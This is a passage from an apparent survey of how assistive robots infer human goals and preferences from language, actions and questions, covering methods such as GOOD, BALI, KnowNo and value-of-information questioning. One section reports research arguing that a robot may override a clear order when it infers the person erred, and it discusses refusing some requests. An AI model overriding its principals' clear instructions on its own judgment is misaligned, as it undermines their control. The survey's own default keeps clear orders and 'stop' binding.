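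A simpler method sets the irrelevant numbers to zero before they enter the network. This worked well with perfect masks but badly with the language model's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. If a wrong mask deletes the laptop's position, the network can't recover it from any demonstration, whereas a penalty makes the network less likely to use the position but leaves it available.

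### How much the words helped

In the simulations, each preference covered five features. For each feature, the mug should be near something, should be far from it, or could be at any distance. This gives 242 possible preferences. The researchers trained one reward network on 40 of them, then tuned and tested it on 30 others, counting how often it ranked two trajectories in the right order. A simpler method, which just feeds the instruction into the reward network, needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well.

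In a harder test, the researchers made the instructions vague by leaving out either the object ("stay close") or the relation ("table"). Only one feature mattered at a time, and the rewritten instructions included it 76.4% of the time. Rewriting also made the masks more selective. Of the numbers they marked as relevant, the share that were actually relevant rose from 0.53 to 0.71. The share of all relevant numbers that they marked fell slightly, from 0.91 to 0.88, so some of the clarifications directed the robot to the wrong thing.

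The abstract reports an improvement of up to 15% over earlier language-based methods. In the test with vague instructions and new preferences, the full method's rate of correct rankings was 21.4% higher than that of the simpler method, which received the instructions without clarification. The larger figure therefore includes the benefits of both rewriting the instructions and using the masks.

For a test on a real arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The networks had learned only in simulation. The researchers used each learned reward to choose among recorded trajectories and measured how far the choice fell short of the best one. The shortfall was 44.8% smaller with the language model's masks than with the simpler method, and 59.4% smaller with perfect masks. Errors in the language model's masks account for the difference between these two figures.

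The experts demonstrated preferences that the researchers had assigned, and nobody tested whether ordinary users would describe their wishes accurately. The mask also can't include anything the state leaves out. None of the 19 numbers records whether the mug has a lid, so the robot still couldn't follow the instruction "keep it away from the laptop when it's open."

### Building the list of goals from a conversation

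CLIPS begins with a list of goals, but a person can ask for things that no designer listed. Ma and colleagues' method, GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), creates the list during the conversation. A language model proposes goals in plain sentences such as "I want cocoa" and removes those that no longer fit. To evaluate each goal, GOOD uses a language model to role-play a person who has that goal, and calculates how likely that person would be to say what the user said. GOOD then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each goal.

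The list always includes "Unspecified", for which the model simulates a person with no stated goal. This lets the robot detect when the right goal is missing. Suppose the other entries are cocoa and noodles, and the user asks for something refreshing. If the request is most likely under "Unspecified", 0.37 times as likely under cocoa and 0.02 times as likely under noodles, the three probabilities are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The robot then looks for new goals. Without "Unspecified", it would have given cocoa a probability of about 0.95. The earlier sugar bowl example needed a similar entry, but the designer had to set its score from recordings of people reaching.

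The first tests of GOOD covered grocery shopping and a simulated household robot, with a language model playing the users. Human raters judged whether the shopping basket or the robot's actions suited each user. GOOD did better than a version that asked a language model for the most likely goal instead of calculating probabilities. But its ratings were not significantly better than those of a much simpler system that gave the language model the whole conversation and kept no list of goals. People can inspect GOOD's list when something goes wrong, but these ratings don't show that keeping the list led to better help.

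*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to goals that change as people talk. For example, a person may ask for cake ingredients, then specify vanilla, then rule out dairy. In one version, the language model compares the candidate sets of goals in pairs, and the sets that win most often guide the robot's actions.

A test on 30 multiple-choice questions separated errors in generating candidate answers from errors in choosing among them. When the right answer was certain to be among 20 candidates, comparing them in pairs found it every time, while asking the model directly found it in 56% to 63% of cases. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, and could leave out the right answer, pairwise comparison was right only 33% of the time, about the same as the other methods.

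### Combining conversation with watching

GOOD doesn't use the person's actions, although somebody who asks for a healthy breakfast and then fetches oats has narrowed things down considerably. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, combine an open list of goals with observation of the task. Their method is called BALI, for Bidirectional Action-Language Inference. The person and the robot take turns, and the robot goes through these steps:

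1. It updates a one-sentence summary of what the person has said and done, to avoid overreacting to a single odd action.
2. A language model lists plausible goals and scores how well each fits the person's words and actions.
3. If the robot is unsure enough, it may ask a question.
4. It builds a tree of possible future actions by both partners, using a language model to discard unlikely branches.
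5. It scores the branches, takes the first action of the best one, and starts again after the person's next action.

An action's score is a weighted sum of how strongly each plausible goal and each stated preference favours it:

S(action) = Σ w_g × F_g(action) + Σ w_l × F_l(action)

F_g is the score from goal g, F_l is the score from preference l, and the designer sets the weights. Suppose cutting fruit scores 0.7 for oatmeal, 0.9 for a fruit parfait and 0.8 for the wish for something healthy. With all the weights at 1, the total is 2.4. Boiling water might score 0.9 for oatmeal but almost nothing for the others. So the robot cuts the fruit, which is useful for either dish.

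The rule for asking compares the robot's uncertainty with the cost of interrupting:

ask if H > C(t) × log n

H is the entropy of the robot's belief, a measure of how evenly the belief is spread over the n goals, and log n is its maximum. Dividing both sides by log n shows that the robot asks when its uncertainty, as a fraction of the maximum, exceeds C(t). Two equally likely goals give a fraction of 1, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47. If C(t) is 0.6, the robot would ask only in the first case. C(t) is high just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum, which makes the robot less likely to ask questions in quick succession.

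In Ghose and colleagues' method, the robot decides whether to ask a question based only on its current uncertainty. It uses expected information afterwards, to choose which question to ask. The robot could therefore interrupt even when none of its questions would help much, although Ghose and colleagues describe it as asking when the expected information outweighs the interruption.

### BALI's results

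The researchers ran 967 simulated cooking trials. In each, a simulated person stated two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and made one of 30 recipes that fitted both. The robot didn't have the list of recipes. The recipes took 22.7 steps on average, and the simulated person made no mistakes, so the researchers attributed every extra step to the robot.

| Method | Extra steps | Best guess correct | Correct goal in top three |
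|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model, preferences only | 13.09 | 56.4% | 87.3% |
| Large language model, preferences only | 11.40 | 45.4% | 74.9% |
| Actions only | 11.75 | 49.8% | 87.3% |
| GOOD | 13.44 | 56.7% | 89.8% |
| BALI without questions | 4.90 | 57.5% | 98.1% |

BALI's best guess was hardly better than GOOD's, yet its robot made about a third as many extra steps, probably because GOOD acted on its single best guess in these trials, while BALI looked ahead and chose actions that suited several goals. That fits the earlier results from shared autonomy, but the researchers didn't test the planner and the combination of evidence separately.

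When the robot could ask questions, the extra steps fell to 4.10 with the small language model and 3.12 with the large one. It asked an average of 1.94 questions per trial. With the small model, about two questions therefore saved less than one step, and many cooks would not think that worth the interruptions.

The other results with questions are inconsistent. The robot's best guess was reportedly correct 75.2% of the time with the small model and 78.9% with the large one, and its last wrong guess reportedly came 6% to 7% of the way through the task. But every guess after the last wrong one is correct, so the accuracy must be at least 93%. One set of figures must be wrong or use a different definition. The number of extra steps doesn't depend on either set, so it is the better measure of what the questions achieved.

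Most of BALI's mistakes in the open setting seem to come from not knowing what people might cook or how they might cook it, since it did much better with this information. When it had the list of 30 recipes, it took 1.92 extra steps without asking questions. When it also had many examples of how to make each recipe, this fell to 0.12, compared with 2.12 for an action-only method with similar examples. When it could also ask questions, it took none.

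The participants in the three real trials were members of the research group who hadn't worked on the project. They cooked with mock ingredients, such as coloured beads for liquids, and said each action aloud so that the robot didn't have to recognise it by sight. One participant asked for "something quick" and started a smoothie, and the robot began blending before all the ingredients were in. Another wanted something healthy. The robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl, inferred from the answer that they were making a salad, and made one move that the participant marked as a mistake.

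Each step took 12 to 14 seconds of computation, even though the robot looked only two actions ahead. That adds up to about five minutes over a recipe of average length. The trials show that the parts work together on a real arm, but they are far too few to show how often the robot would help or whether people would tolerate the wait.

### Whether the robot should do as it is told

All these methods let the robot go beyond a person's words, so it may also act against them. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), using a simple model in which a person repeatedly orders the robot to take some action. An obedient robot always complies, while an inferring robot treats each order as evidence about the person's weights, then does what seems best for the person.

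"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot that infers what a person wants from their orders does at least as well on average as one that simply obeys them, provided its model of the person is right. It does better unless the person always gives the best possible order. To do better, it must sometimes disobey.

In the example of the three paths past the laptop, suppose the robot again starts undecided between weights of (2, 0) and (2, 2) on length and nearness to the laptop. If the person's first order is to take path A, straight over the laptop, the average laptop weight falls to 0.54. Path A still has the lowest penalty, so the robot obeys. If the person instead orders path B, around the laptop, three times before ordering A, the average laptop weight is still 1.12 after the order for A. A's penalty is then 3.12 and B's is 2.94, so the robot takes B and treats the order for A as a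 mistake.

That is the right decision if the order was a slip. But the person may have said "over the laptop" because they had just closed the lid, and the robot has no feature for whether the lid is closed. In simulations with ten features, Milli and colleagues found that a robot with missing features could do worse than one that simply obeyed. A robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient and still did better than one that simply obeyed. They recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

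They also propose a test for missing features. If a robot has the right features and chooses the weights that make the orders most likely, without favouring any weights beforehand, it should almost always agree with a person's first order. So the robot obeys for an initial period (ten orders in their simulations) and checks whether it would have agreed with each order if that order had come first. If it would often have disagreed, its features are probably wrong and it should keep obeying. The test protected the robot when features were missing and only slightly reduced its performance otherwise.

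A robot can depart from an order by filling in what the order leaves out or by overriding it. CLIPS filled in an order when it fetched a second key, and there is good evidence for doing this, since robots that followed the words literally needed about one and a half times as many steps. The evidence for overriding a clear order comes from proofs and simulations in which the robot mostly had the right features. A sensible default is to infer the details people leave out, obey what they state clearly, and tell them if the two seem to conflict. The robot should obey "stop" whatever it has inferred, because that order is clear enough.

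Robots should refuse some orders because of their consequences. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) considers a care-home resident with a mental condition who asks a robot for a knife in the dining room. It recommends that the robot suggest an alternative where it can. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) adds that machines are sometimes wrong too, so operators should not accept every refusal. In cases like the knife request, knowing what the resident wants doesn't settle whether the robot should comply, since somebody else may be in danger.

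### Models that turn instructions directly into movement

Much of the newest work has no separate step for inferring what a person wants. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements. DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026) describes one example, NEO-VLA, from Nanyang Technological University, SenseTime and Ropedia. Most such models first compress the image with a separate vision network, which can lose details of edges and depth that a gripper needs. NEO-VLA feeds the pixels almost directly into a 2-billion-parameter network that processes images and words together.

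After full training, NEO-VLA completed 95.3% of tasks on LIBERO, a standard simulated test, and 69.4% on a harder one, RoboTwin 2.0, when the researchers randomised the scenes. They also gave a real robot three tasks, such as placing a tennis ball on top of a can, with 50 demonstrations of each. NEO-VLA performed about as well as π0.5, a leading model of this kind.

When the researchers trained the model only on robot actions, it lost its ability to understand and produce text, and its success rate in the randomised scenes was 10.7%. When they kept general language and image tasks in the training, the rate was 69.4%. Understanding language seems to help a robot cope with unfamiliar scenes as well as unfamiliar words.

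Other developers are adding ways for robots to learn from people and adjust plans. Meituan trained its model on 15,060 hours of movement from 12 kinds of robot, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026). When a person takes over, the correction is used in training as a good example and the movement it replaced as a bad one. This resembles the comparisons that Losey's group uses to train policies. SenseTime's SenseNova-RoboRSI-27B either calls a vision-language-action model or writes code to control the arm, and it changes its approach if an attempt fails. DoNews' *商汤发布机器人视觉语言模型SenseNova-RoboRSI-27B正式版* (2026) reports that it averaged 34.7 on RoboDojo, a simulated test, which is higher than GPT-6 Astra's score.

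The success rates for NEO-VLA count finished tasks, so they measure whether the robot followed the instruction. A robot told to put the ball on the can passes if the ball ends up there, even if its arm swung past somebody's face on the way. A model may well have picked up common wishes from its training data, such as keeping a full cup level, but these scores can't show whether it has.

A test of whether a model infers unstated wishes would have to keep the instruction the same and change something that affects what the person wants. For example, the researchers could ask for the coffee with the laptop open and then with it closed, or have two people with different preferences give the same order. A model that had inferred these wishes would change its route, while one that only followed the instruction would not.

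## Deciding when to ask, what to ask and when to probe

If a robot can't tell whether somebody minds it carrying coffee over their laptop, it can pick a route anyway, ask, or *probe*. Probing means doing something that leaves the person with a revealing choice, then watching what they choose. For example, a robot that doesn't know whether somebody is making stew or salad can chop the onions that both dishes need, then see whether the person puts them in the pan or the bowl.

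Acting at once is best if the robot guesses right, but a wrong guess may leave the person with something to undo. A question takes up the person's attention. A probe takes up less, but the person's next move may not show clearly what they want. To choose, the robot has to estimate how much it would learn from each option and whether that would improve what it does next.

### How much an answer would tell the robot

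*Entropy* measures how uncertain a belief is. If the belief b gives goal g the probability b(g), then:

H(b) = −Σ b(g) × log₂ b(g)

The unit is the bit. Two equally likely goals give an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty gives 0.

Suppose the person is making stew (probability 0.4), salad (0.3), a parfait (0.2) or pasta (0.1). The entropy is about 1.85 bits, slightly less than the 2 bits for four equally likely dishes. The *information gain* of a question q is the amount by which the robot expects the answer to reduce this:

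IG(q) = H(b) − Σ P(y) × H(b_y)

The sum runs over the possible answers y, and b_y is the belief after each.

"Will it go on the stove?" separates stew and pasta from salad and parfait, and yes and no are equally likely. A yes leaves stew at 0.8 and pasta at 0.2, with an entropy of 0.72 bits. A no leaves salad at 0.6 and parfait at 0.4, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. The average is 0.85 bits, which is 1 bit less than before the question. No yes-or-no question can gain the robot more than that. "Is it pasta?" gains it only about 0.47 bits, because the robot already expects that the answer will probably be no. BALI, the cooking system of Ghose and colleagues, uses information gain to choose its questions, and a robot can also use it to choose pairs of trajectories for a person to compare.

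### Informative questions that aren't worth asking

Now suppose dirty plates cover the worktop, and the robot has to clear them before anybody can cook. The stove question would still give the robot 1 bit of information, but the robot will clear the plates whatever the answer. It should wait to ask, unless the person is about to leave the room. By the time the worktop is clear, the person may have picked up the pan and made the question unnecessary.

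A better measure is the *value of information*, which compares what the robot could achieve with and without the answer. *Value of Information* (2026) defines the net value of a question as:

V(q) = Σ P(y) × max U(a | b_y) − max U(a | b) − c(q)

U(a | b) is the expected benefit of action a under belief b, each maximum is over the robot's actions, and c(q) is the penalty for asking question q. The robot asks the question with the highest net value, repeating this until no question has a positive net value, and then acts.

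With the plates gone, the robot can fetch the pan or the bowl. Suppose the right one saves the person 20 seconds, the wrong one delays them by 20 seconds, and a question takes 5 seconds of their time. The pan and the bowl are equally likely to be right, so fetching one without asking saves no time on average.

| Question | Information gain | Expected saving | Saving minus cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
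| Which dish is it? | 1.85 bits | 20 s | 15 s |
| Will it go on the stove? | 1.00 bit | 20 s | 15 s |
| Is it stew? | 0.97 bits | 16 s | 11 s |
| Does it have carrots in it? (yes for stew and salad) | 0.88 bits | 4 s | −1 s |
| Is it pasta? | 0.47 bits | 4 s | −1 s |

Stew and salad need different containers, so asking "Is it stew?" helps the robot choose one. The carrot question is almost as informative but saves only a quarter as much time. Asking for the name of the dish gives much more information than the stove question but doesn't help the robot choose a container any better, although it could help with later steps.

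A robot may also need to ask for permission. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) separates the record of what the user has authorised from the system's belief about what they want. A robot may be almost certain that somebody wants the old soup thrown away and still need their consent.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied the calculation to requests in ordinary language. Its assistant, REVOIR, uses a language model to list what the user might want. It predicts how a user with each wish would answer a question, then estimates how much better it could act after hearing the answer. It asks only if asking is worth more than acting immediately. In a household planning test, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly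 a fifth as many questions. It also did better than a version that always asked. Language models played all the users, so the test doesn't show whether people would find the questions reasonable.

REVOIR also accounts for whether the user could correct a mistake afterwards. In a question-answering test where corrections were easy to make, it often calculated that asking first had no advantage over answering and waiting to be corrected. The same reasoning applies to a robot that fetches a bowl when the person wanted a pan, but not to one carrying coffee over a keyboard, because the coffee may spill before the person corrects the robot.

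People may decide when to ask questions in a similar way. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask when their best available action could turn out much worse than the one they would choose with full information. If so, a robot that follows this rule should tend to ask when its partner would have asked in its place.

### How sure is sure enough

After a failure, the robot faces the same choice. If a mug slips out of its gripper, it can act on its own diagnosis or ask the person what went wrong. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, worked out how reliable the robot's diagnosis has to be before acting is the better choice. In their example, the right repair costs 1 unit, a wrong repair adds 10, and a question costs 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If p is the probability that the robot's diagnosis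 is right, the expected costs are:

acting: 11 − 10p

asking: 6 − 1.5p

Acting and asking have equal expected costs when p, the probability that the robot is right, is about 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time expects a cost of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80%, the costs are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The threshold depends heavily on the cost of the question. If a question costs 1, the robot should ask whenever p is below 0.82. If it costs 10, the robot should never ask.

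The calculation needs a value for p, and the robot's stated confidence may be useless as an estimate. Pathak and Krishna tested six open vision-language models on simulated failures. When a grasp had failed, one model always gave its confidence as 50 out of 100 and another always gave 100. None of the six sensibly adjusted how often it asked when the penalty for asking changed. Three asked almost every time, whether the penalty was 1 or 10, and another asked less than a third of the time even when the penalty was low. The models were fairly small, at 7 to 16 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. Rather than rely on stated confidence, a builder can measure how often the robot is right on a set of test cases and use that as p.

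The robot should also check its own sensors before interrupting anyone. In these simulations, a classifier could identify the cause of a failed grasp 99% of the time from force measurements but only about 55% of the time from camera images. Once they received the force readings as text, four of the six models diagnosed failures better than always guessing the most common cause would.

### KnowNo and guaranteed success rates

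An older approach doesn't require anyone to put a price on questions. In KnowNo, a system that Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built around a language model, the user chooses a success rate and the robot asks often enough to reach it. It uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a set of options that includes the right one at a chosen rate. For a target of 85%, it works like this:

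1. *Collect examples.* The builder gathers scenarios like those the robot will meet and labels the right action in each. Ren and colleagues used 400.
2. *Score the options.* In each scenario, the language model proposes four actions, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The model then treats them as a multiple-choice question, and the probability it gives each letter is that option's score.
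3. *Set the threshold.* For each example, the system subtracts the score of the right action from 1. It sorts the 400 results from smallest to largest and takes the 341st, which leaves just over 85% of the examples at or below it. Call this value q.
4. *Act or ask.* In a new scene, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks for help.

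Suppose q is 0.80, so the robot keeps options that score at least 0.20. Somebody tells it to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, the robot keeps both options and asks which bowl to use. If the scores are 0.85 and 0.10, it keeps only the plastic bowl and takes it without asking. Ren and colleagues make the threshold slightly stricter to allow for an unlucky choice of calibration examples.

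The guarantee is an average over many scenarios, so a robot could reach 85% overall and still fail much more often on one kind of instruction. It also holds only if new scenarios resemble the calibration examples, the person answers correctly, the system describes the objects correctly to the language model, and the arm can do what the plan requires. In trials with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot completed the task only 76% of the time.

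The guarantee also doesn't limit the number of questions. In a task where a robot arm sorted toy food according to somebody's tastes, KnowNo completed 74% of trials against a target of 75%, compared with 38% without help. But the robot asked for help at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. When the researchers replaced the language model in the kitchen task with GPT-3.5, which had a bias towards the last two options in the list, the plans were still right at the target rate, but the robot had to ask in 86% of cases instead of 67%. With a weaker model, the robot therefore interrupts people more often, which at least makes the problem visible.

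Later work has tried to reduce unnecessary questions. *Introspective Planning* (2024) found that when the instruction was already clear, KnowNo asked much more often than the paper's own method. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists a 2026 method that states a plan's assumptions and revises the plan against them. KnowNo's other weakness is that it counts every failure equally, whether the robot chooses the wrong spoon or puts a metal bowl in the microwave.

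More recent systems penalize the robot for each question it asks. *Ask When It Pays* (2026) does this for robots searching a building for a particular object, and gives larger penalties for questions whose answers are more informative. This is a fair way to measure how much of the search the robot managed alone, but it poorly reflects the burden on people, since an answer like "it's in the kitchen" is informative and takes little effort to say.

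### Asking for the demonstration that is missing

A robot may also need to ask about the weights in its cost function. Suppose in five demonstrations a person keeps the cup within a few degrees of level but passes anywhere from 5 to 50 centimetres from the laptop. An ordinary fit would give the laptop a low weight, but the person may care about the laptop and have been too busy keeping the cup level to attend to it.

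Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, represent this by giving each feature its own rationality parameter. Written for costs, with f_i for the total of feature i along the path, the noisy-rational model becomes:

P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(−Σ β_i × θ_i × f_i(ξ))

Here β_i is how consistently the person attends to feature i while demonstrating, and θ_i is how much they care about it. Only their product affects the probability. If β_i is zero, every value of θ_i fits the demonstrations equally well, so more demonstrations of the same kind won't help the robot estimate θ_i.

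Their method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. A language model first removes features that people are unlikely to care about, such as the distance to a fork, because people have no reason to keep these consistent. To judge whether a remaining feature varies a lot, the method simulates demonstrators who attend to it and others who ignore it, then compares the spread in the real demonstrations with both. Suppose the robot starts with equal odds that a person attended to the laptop or ignored it. If the observed spread is four times as likely from someone who ignored the laptop, the probability that this person ignored it is 0.80.

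The robot then names the neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. When it refits the weights, it gives that feature a low β in the original demonstrations and a high β in the new ones, and does the reverse for the other features. In simulations, this method recovered the right cost function with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about features at random.

High variance is a useful warning sign, but checking for it would probably miss a feature that couldn't vary. If the laptop was always at the far end of the room, the robot would infer that the person had carefully controlled the distance to it.

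### What the explanation changed

Merker and colleagues tested the request with 12 people and a real arm carrying a mug. All participants knew that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. The robot asked for demonstrations in three ways: with no guidance, after showing the movement it had learned, or with an explanation that named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers added the new demonstrations to a fixed earlier set, refitted the reward, and measured how much the robot's behaviour improved or worsened on a scale from 0 to 1.

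| Request | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Explanation naming the feature | +0.021 |
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| After watching the robot | −0.016 |

The explanation did significantly better than the other two (p < 0.001), though the differences were small. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether the robot can detect what real people have neglected.

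Most of the benefit came from how the robot interpreted the new demonstrations. When the researchers gave every feature the same β, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When they applied the feature-specific weighting to all three kinds of request, the differences were no longer significant. But a robot can justify that weighting only if it knows what the person was attending to, and naming the feature gives it reason to think the person was attending to that feature. After watching the robot's movement, by contrast, people often misjudged which feature was at fault.

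The explanation didn't significantly reduce people's workload. Five people liked it best, five preferred to watch the robot first, and two preferred no guidance. People also interpreted the wording differently. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some moved the mug as far away as they could, while others brought it closer to show what distance was safe. Conflicting demonstrations like these weaken the evidence the robot asked for. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour and having the robot first ask whether a feature matters at all. People can answer that question in one word, whereas each demonstration in the study took about 16 seconds.

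### Letting the next step answer the question

Asking isn't always practical, because the person may be on the phone or find it difficult to speak. The robot can then try to arrange the work so that the person's next step shows what they want.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, call the moments when this works *critical decision points*. These are situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. To find them, the robot adds up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

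M(s, h) = Σ D(π_i, π_j)

Here s is the current situation, h is the history of actions, and π_i gives the probabilities of the person's next action if their goal is i. D measures how much two such sets of probabilities differ. The situation is a critical decision point if M exceeds a threshold.

In the four-dish example, D is 0 if two cooks would do the same thing and 1 if they would do different things. If a pan and a bowl are on the worktop, a cook making stew or pasta would reach for the pan, and a cook making salad or parfait would reach for the bowl. The cooks' actions differ for four of the six pairs of dishes, so M is 4. If every cook would start by fetching a spoon, M is 0, and the robot learns nothing from watching them do it.

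The robot plans by building a tree of its own possible actions and the person's likely responses, four moves deep. To keep the tree manageable, it follows only the five most likely actions at each point. It scores each branch on whether its actions would suit many of the possible dishes and on how much the branch would change the robot's belief about the goal. It takes the first action on the best branch, watches what the person does, and plans again.

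Suppose the person is making either salad or stew, and most of the ingredients the two dishes share are on the worktop. The robot fetches the rest but doesn't put any in the pan or the bowl. The person then has to choose a container, which shows which dish they are making. Javdani and colleagues' hindsight optimisation also favours actions that suit several goals, but it never chooses an action in order to learn from the person's response.

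### Results and limits of critical decision points

Ghose and colleagues tested the planner with simulated cooks making 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average:

| Method | Average extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points | 0.70 |
| Information-gain maximisation | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring past actions | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 |

The robot that maximised information gain was also rewarded for helping with the most likely dish, but it tended to commit to a dish too early. In one trial it fetched an onion for somebody making a smoothie. Bayesian Delegation, which infers who is doing which subtask, was at a disadvantage because it was designed for partners who act at the same time, and Ghose and colleagues had to adapt it to taking turns.

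The new planner usually did not stop making wrong guesses until around the middle of a recipe, yet it wasted less than one step, so much of its advantage must have come from doing useful work while it was still unsure. A further test supports this. A robot that considered only whether its actions suited many dishes predicted the goal well but took unnecessary steps, while one that considered only how much its belief would change wasted fewer steps but predicted the goal poorly. If the robot learned the goal mainly by steering towards informative moments, we would expect the opposite. A likely explanation is that when the robot does the steps that many dishes share, it leaves the person with the distinctive ones, and the person reveals the goal by doing them.

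The results depend on favourable conditions. The robot had a complete list of the recipes and the ways to make them. The cooks made no mistakes, never changed their minds and took strict turns with the robot, and neither partner could wait or repeat an action. A real person could spoil the plan by pausing to check a message. In two trials on a physical robot, the planner wasted one step in one trial and three in the other, while the other methods wasted between seven and ten. But one of the researchers played the cook, so these trials show only that the system runs on a real arm.

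### What questions cost the person

How much a question burdens a person depends on what they are doing at the time, though the calculations above treat it as a known number. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which people doing computer tasks were slower, made more errors and felt more anxious when interrupted in the middle of a task rather than at a natural break. This suggests that a robot should wait to ask until the person has put the plate down.

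If the robot waits too long, however, the person has to remember what they were doing. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoAsk*, had 18 people tidy household objects and teach a robot about them, for instance who owned a cup and what they drank from it. The robot asked its questions through smart glasses, either during the tidying or afterwards. In a third version, people decided for themselves what to tell it. The ratings are out of 7, and higher numbers are worse:

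| | Questions during the task | Questions afterwards | Person decides what to teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt interrupted | 3.20 | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| Had to reconstruct the situation | 3.56 | 5.33 | 3.94 |
| Had to keep track of what the robot lacked | 2.72 | 2.87 | 4.67 |

The overall difference in interruption was not significant (p = 0.096), so that result is tentative. The differences in the other two rows were significant. Eleven people liked questions during the task best, five preferred them afterwards, and two preferred to lead the teaching. Overall workload was about the same in all three versions. The participants were 19 to 33 years old and handled the researchers' objects as if they owned them, which may have made the questions feel less intrusive than they would at home.

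Repeated questions also wear people out. BALI's rule for asking spaces the questions out but doesn't limit the total. *PACT* (2026) penalises the total by dividing the robot's accuracy by 1 plus the average number of questions per step. A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks at every second step scores 0.60, which is lower than the 0.65 for a robot that is right 65% of the time and never asks. That ranking may be sensible if the robot is fetching spoons, but not if it is carrying hot coffee past somebody's arm, so the score also has to account for how much harm a mistake could do.

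A question is also a poor one if the person can't answer it reliably. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, note that questions chosen only for how well they separate the options can lead to wrong or hesitant answers, and then to more questions, so their robot also considers how easy a question is to answer. Suppose the cook hasn't decided how to prepare the meal, and a yes or no to "Will it go on the stove?" is wrong 20% of the time. The information gain falls from 1 bit to 0.28, and the expected saving falls from 20 seconds to 12. "Is it stew?" would be the better question if the person can answer it with certainty, since it still saves 16 seconds. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) similarly argued that when people are asked to compare trajectories, information gain favours questions they can answer,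 provided the robot models their errors realistically.

The robot must also understand the reply. Pathak and Krishna's simulated person normally named the cause of a failure in the same words as the robot's list of options. When the replies became more natural, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", one model went from correctly diagnosing 79% of failures after asking to 54%, and another went from 77% to 48%. Two other models did about as well as before. Builders should therefore test the questions with people who answer in their own words, and consider the risk of misunderstanding the answer when deciding whether the robot should ask.

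## Allowing for people who teach and adapt

When a robot asks someone a question, they find out that it is trying to learn and may start to behave differently. They may carry the next cup in an exaggerated curve around the laptop to show the robot that it should avoid the laptop, or move the laptop before the arm arrives. After a few days they may leave all the cups to the robot. A robot that assumes the person doesn't know it is learning would take the exaggerated curve for their normal route, and might conclude from the untouched cups that they no longer care whether anyone clears them.

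Dragan explains why solving the full game between person and robot is impractical. She describes three simpler models of how a person responds to a robot, each of which works in some settings and fails in others.

### Partners who share the robot's goal

The *perfect collaborator* model assumes that the person wants exactly what the robot wants and plans perfectly. The robot plans for both of them, as if it controlled the person's body as well as its own:

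(u_R*, u_H*) = argmax R(x, u_R, u_H)

Here u_R and u_H are the robot's and the person's sequences of actions, R is their shared total reward, and argmax picks the pair of sequences with the highest reward. People depart from this plan almost immediately, so the robot takes only its first step, looks at what the person did, and plans again. This kind of replanning made the reactive robot faster than the fixed one in the online route game.

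Replanning can't help if the person's mistake is hard to reverse. In a handover study that Dragan describes, participants took an object from a robot and put it down somewhere else. People tend to take an object in whatever way is most comfortable at that moment, even if they then have to twist their arm or change their grip to put it down. The *short-sighted collaborator* model therefore assumes that the person shares the robot's goal but considers only the current step.

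Suppose the robot is handing over a mug that belongs on a high shelf. With invented scores for discomfort:

| How the robot holds the mug | Person's grip | Discomfort when taking it | Discomfort at the shelf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle towards the person | Handle | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| | Rim | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Handle to the side | Handle | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| | Rim | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |

A robot that expects a perfect collaborator turns the handle towards the person, because the best total is then 3. But a short-sighted person takes the handle, and the total is 7. A robot that expects this turns the handle to the side, which makes the rim the more comfortable grip, and the total is 3.5.

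This model fails if the robot is wrong about where the mug is going or what the person finds comfortable. In *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, Bestick, Pandya and colleagues address comfort by having the robot learn each person's cost function. The robot hands over objects in different positions and uses how the person takes each one as evidence of which postures suit them.

### Drivers who want something else

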